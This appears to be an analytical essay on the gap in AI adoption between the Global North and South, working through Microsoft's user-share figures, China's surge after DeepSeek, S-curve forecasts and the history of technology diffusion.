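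### A wider gap and a steady ratio

| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft. For the last, RYT9 and IT之家 give the same figures for the North, the South and the world, but for the United Arab Emirates RYT9 gives 73.3% and IT之家 gives 70.1%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Al-Ittihad's *مايكروسوفت* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report on the same Microsoft study, also gives 73.3%, and 70.1% was the Emirates' share a quarter earlier. The second-quarter figures still seem to be the newest available, since Nam was using them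 in mid-November.

Microsoft wrote that AI adoption grew "nearly twice as fast" in the North as in the South in the second half of 2025, and more than twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026. Both statements are correct in percentage points. The North gained 1.8 points and then 2.8, while the South gained 1.0 and then 1.3. Relative to each group's starting level, however, the gains in the second half of 2025 were almost equal, at 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. In the second quarter of 2026, the South grew slightly faster in relative terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%, although rounding could account for the difference.

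If two savings accounts holding $2,000 and $1,000 both earn 5% interest, the difference between them grows from $1,000 to $1,050 after a year, although the first still holds twice as much as the second. Over the whole period in the table, AI use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. If both had grown by 26%, the gap would have widened from 9.8 to 12.3 points, so equal growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the widening.

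In the North, 12.6 more people in every 100 use AI than in the South, and this gap in points is the better measure of how many people are missing out. The ratio of the two rates is more useful for judging whether something is slowing the South down. It has barely moved, so the widening gap is not a sign that poor electricity, connections or skills have become a greater obstacle.

### Room among people who already have the skills

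In the North, 70.1% of people have digital skills and 28.8% use AI, so about 41 of every 100 people have the skills but don't use AI. In the South the figure is 32. With about 1.1 billion people of working age in the North and 4.2 billion in the South, roughly 1.8 billion people have digital skills but don't use AI. That is nearly twice the one billion people who Microsoft estimates use AI now.

Some countries have already used much of this room. At 73.3%, AI use in the Emirates is higher than the North's average share of people with digital skills. The Emirates may be a special case, but AI use is between 43% and 46% in Spain, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, far above the North's average.

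Having the skills to use AI is different from wanting to use it, and some people have tried it and stopped. Microsoft said in November 2025 that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools, but its estimate for the second half of that year implies about 860 million users. If both figures are right, more than 300 million people had tried AI and then not used it for months. The gap may instead come from different methods, and comparison with OpenAI's data suggests that Microsoft's estimate of current users is too low.

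The size of the pool is also uncertain. The ITU's test of basic information skills is easy to pass, so many of the 1.8 billion may struggle to use a chatbot well. If Microsoft undercounts AI users in China, as the official survey there suggests, the South has less room for growth in AI use than Microsoft's figures imply.

Any new technology has a large drop-off at first. In 2005, about 16% of the world's people used the internet and about four-fifths had electricity, so roughly 80% of those with electricity were offline. Today about 17% are. A funnel drawn in 2005 would have had its largest drop-off at the internet stage, and much of that drop-off disappeared as phones became cheaper, networks spread and more services went online. The large drop-off before AI use in 2026 therefore suggests room for growth, but much of it may only reflect how new AI is.

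### China after DeepSeek

People who already have an internet connection can take up AI quickly, as happened in China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed about as well as the best American models of the time, and the company's chatbot became very popular across the country. Misra and colleagues found that AI use in China roughly doubled after the launch.

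Their data are weak for China, but the country's official internet survey found the same pattern. It counted 249 million generative AI users in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. Over the same six months, the number of internet users rose only from 1.108 billion to 1.123 billion. The share of internet users who used AI therefore rose from about 22% to 46%, while the earlier stages of the funnel hardly changed.

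The product changed, and people came across it more easily. American chatbots were not officially available in China, and no earlier Chinese chatbot had attracted as much attention as DeepSeek's. Other Chinese companies soon built DeepSeek's model into their own apps, and Tencent began testing it in Weixin, the messaging app that most Chinese adults use. South Korea had a similar surge in 2025, after a craze for AI pictures and improvements in AI models' Korean.

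Microsoft's list of the economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 is consistent with this. South Korea had the largest rise, 43%, followed by Thailand, Japan, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey, all above 30%. Twelve of the 15 economies on the list are in Asia, and none is in Sub-Saharan Africa, where the earlier stages have the most room to improve. This growth cannot come mainly from new electricity or internet connections, because countries such as South Korea and Japan had few people left to connect.

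The pattern is also what one would expect if electricity and the internet were prerequisites for using AI. A new chatbot can gain hundreds of millions of users in a few months only if those people already have phones and internet connections. In a country where a tenth of the people are online, a doubling of AI use like China's would still leave at least nine-tenths of the population without it.

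### When the earlier stages would cap AI use

If nobody can use AI without digital skills, AI use in the South cannot exceed 48.2% until more people have those skills. The South's AI use rose by 3.1 percentage points in about a year, from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. This annual pace is approximate because the first figure covers six months and the last covers three.

At that pace, the South would need about four years, until 2030, to gain the 12.6 points that would bring it to the North's present level of 28.8%. It would need about ten years from now to gain the 32 points that would bring it to its own present skills share. The cap therefore would not limit adoption soon, at least on average.

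The cap is also likely to rise in the meantime. The ITU's estimates of the share of the world's people online rose by about 2.5 points a year between 2024 and 2026. If internet use in the South rose at that pace and the same proportion of internet users had basic skills, the skills share would rise by almost two points a year, and AI use would take much longer than ten years to catch up. People can use AI without the skills the ITU counts, so the share of people online is closer to a true limit. Even if that share stayed at 65.7%, AI use would take about 16 years to reach it on its current trend.

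Some countries may be much closer to the cap than the average. In Kenya, about 36% of people are online and 8.7% of working-age people use AI. Kenya's AI share rose by 0.9 percentage points in the nine months to the first quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 20 years to reach 36%. The cap would be closest in a country like Burundi, where fewer than one person in ten is online, but Burundi's AI figure is a regional average, so the country's actual distance from the cap is unknown.

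The earlier stages matter even when AI use is far below the cap they set. Microsoft wrote that a lack of electricity, connectivity and skills continues to "constrain adoption". This could mean that internet use caps AI use, or that having fewer people online lowers AI use from the start. Suppose that 50 of a town's 100 people are online and 10 of them use AI. The cap has no effect yet, because AI use could grow fivefold before reaching it. But if all 100 people were online, perhaps 15 or 20 would use AI today. The second meaning is easier to defend, and it does not depend on a forecast of when AI use will reach the cap.

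### Why a straight line may mislead

A straight line assumes that AI use grows by the same number of points every year. Most technologies instead follow an S-curve, and the usual formula for one is

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the speed, t is time and m is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The number of new users each year depends on how many people already use the technology, since they show it to others, and on how many are left to adopt it. Growth is therefore fastest at half the ceiling.

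The table applies four assumptions to the South's figures for the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, treating them as a year apart.

| Assumption | Years to reach 28.8% | Years to reach 48.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 points a year | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| 24% growth a year | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 48.2% | 3.5 | approaches it but never reaches it |

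The estimates for the skills share vary more than those for the North's present level, which are fairly close together. The two S-curves also show why it is hard to tell in advance whether a cap exists. In the second quarter of 2027, the curve with a ceiling of 100% would put AI use at 19.9%, and the curve with a ceiling of 48.2% would put it at 19.6%. Microsoft's estimates are not accurate enough to tell these apart. Even three years from now, the curves would differ by only about two percentage points. Continued steady growth in AI use in the South is therefore no evidence against a cap.

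Generative AI also seems to have spread without the slow start of a textbook S-curve. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the first half of 2025 AI use had reached 22.9% in the North, an average gain of about nine percentage points a year. Since then, the North has gained about six points a year. In the South, the annual gain has fallen from about five points to three. This is probably because people could immediately try a chatbot on devices they already owned, which made the first wave unusually large.

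If this slowdown means that growth has passed its fastest point, AI use is already above half its ceiling. The ceiling would then be below about 58% in the North and 33% in the South, and the South would never come near its skills cap. But a new product can speed up growth again, as happened in China and South Korea, for example, and a single smooth curve does not allow for this. A forecast for the next two or three years is reasonable, but one for 2036 depends mostly on the choice of curve.

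### How much connecting people would add

The most important prediction for policy is that people who get a connection will start using AI. But newcomers will probably adopt it less often than people already online, who tend to be richer and better educated. In rural Kenya, free electricity connections did not lead households to acquire more of anything else within about three years.

In the South, about 34% of people are offline, and about 25% of internet users use AI. If everyone offline came online and used AI at that rate, the South's AI use would rise by roughly 8.5 percentage points, ignoring the difference in age groups between the two figures. If newcomers used it at half that rate, the rise would be about 4 points. On the current trend, AI use in the South rises by 4 to 8.5 points in one and a half to three years without any effort to connect everyone. Connecting everyone would take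 about 14 years if internet use rose by 2.5 points a year.

So in the next few years, most of the growth in the South's AI use is likely to come from people who are already online. This weakens Microsoft's claim that the benefits will stay uneven until the gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills close, because AI use could rise a great deal before then.

The case for connecting people gets stronger over time, because the gain depends on the share of internet users who adopt AI, and that share is rising. If it reached 50%, connecting the remaining 34 of every 100 people would raise the share of the population using AI by about 17 percentage points, twice as much as today, or by about 8.5 points if newcomers adopted AI at half the rate. Networks and cheap phones take years to reach people, so a government that waits until nearly all its internet users have adopted AI will start too late.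 Other benefits of being online, such as access to jobs and payments, may justify the expense in any case.

Most Africans within reach of a mobile signal still do not use mobile internet, so subsidizing phones might raise AI use more than new masts or electricity connections would. No phone experiment comparable to the Kenyan electricity experiment has tested this yet.

### What earlier technologies did

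Microsoft called AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, ahead of the internet, the personal computer and the smartphone. The comparison favors AI because the internet needed cables, modems and computers that most people did not have, while AI could use devices and networks that were already in place. AI's rapid spread shows how much the earlier stages help, at least in places that have them.

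In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced the spread of 15 earlier technologies, including steamships, telephones and personal computers, through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. That estimate depends on their economic model being roughly right about how technology raises output.

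Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) uses data on 25 technologies to separate two ways a poor country can fall behind. A technology may arrive late, which shifts the country's adoption curve to the right, or it may arrive but never reach the same level of use, which shifts the curve down. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up in arrival times. Steamships took more than a century on average to reach a country, while the internet took less than a decade. But over two centuries, poor countries fell further behind rich ones in how intensively they used these technologies.

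In their account, the late arrival of technology explains much of the widening of incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in use explain the widening in the twentieth. Mobile phones are a recent example of differences in use. Most countries got them within a few years of one another, yet mobile broadband subscriptions in high-income countries still use about six times as much data as those in low-income ones.

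Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity is broader than depth of use. For telephones, it reflects both how many people have one and how many each owner has. For AI, it would cover both the share of people who use it and how much each user does with it.

AI fits the first half of this history closely, since chatbots became available in most countries within months of ChatGPT's release. If the South were only late, it would follow the North's path a few years behind, and its AI use would be growing faster in relative terms than the North's because more people are left to adopt. With a ceiling of 100% and the same speed as the North, the South's AI use would have risen from 13.1% to about 17.0% by the second quarter of 2026, but it rose to 16.2%. The difference is small and depends on doubtful estimates for China, but it fits a lower adoption curve better than a late start alone.

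The pattern may not repeat, because many of the technologies in the two studies were expensive equipment, such as railways, tractors and machine tools, which a country had to buy or build before anyone could use them. A basic chatbot costs its user nothing beyond a phone and some data. It can also improve without the user buying anything, as it has for Korean and Japanese speakers.

### Faster growth and shallower use in poorer countries

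OpenAI's data on ChatGPT suggest that poorer countries are catching up. The company reported that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Chatterji and colleagues, who analysed the data, measured users as a share of the people online, so the growth they found came from a larger share of internet users adopting ChatGPT, not from more people getting online.

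AI use can grow faster in a poor country than in a rich one while the gap between them in percentage points widens. Suppose that 20% of internet users in a rich country use ChatGPT and 2% in a poor one. If use grows by 30% in the rich country and by 120% in the poor one, the shares become 26% and 4.4%. The ratio between them falls from 10 to about 6, but the gap grows from 18 percentage points to almost 22.

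That still differs from Microsoft's figures, in which the ratio between North and South has hardly moved, but the two sources cover different periods and groups. OpenAI's comparison ends in May 2025, about when Microsoft's series begins, and Microsoft's South includes middle-income countries as well as the poorest. Microsoft may also be missing growth that appears in OpenAI's data. For example, a Kenyan who starts using ChatGPT on a phone and never uses a computer does not directly change Microsoft's estimate, which starts from Windows data. Most new users in poor countries probably use only phones, which suggests that the South's true growth is faster than 24%.

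Evidence on depth of use is less encouraging. Claude use has become slightly more concentrated in the countries that use it most. Anthropic's January report found that people in richer countries used Claude more often for work and personal matters, while people in poorer countries used it more often for coursework. Studying with AI may well bring benefits later, but it does not raise output immediately as work does.

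Depth of use has also been growing much faster than the number of users. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI rose by 18% worldwide. Over roughly the same period, according to Microsoft, the number of code changes merged each month on the software platform GitHub with the help of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, rose about 28-fold, from 83,000 to 2.3 million. AI User Share does not capture this growth in the use of agents because it counts only people.

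Microsoft does not break the coding figures down by income. But programming with an agent usually requires a computer, a good connection and a paid subscription, all of which are scarcer in poor countries. The South could therefore match the North's present share of users around 2030 and still be far behind in how much work people do with AI.
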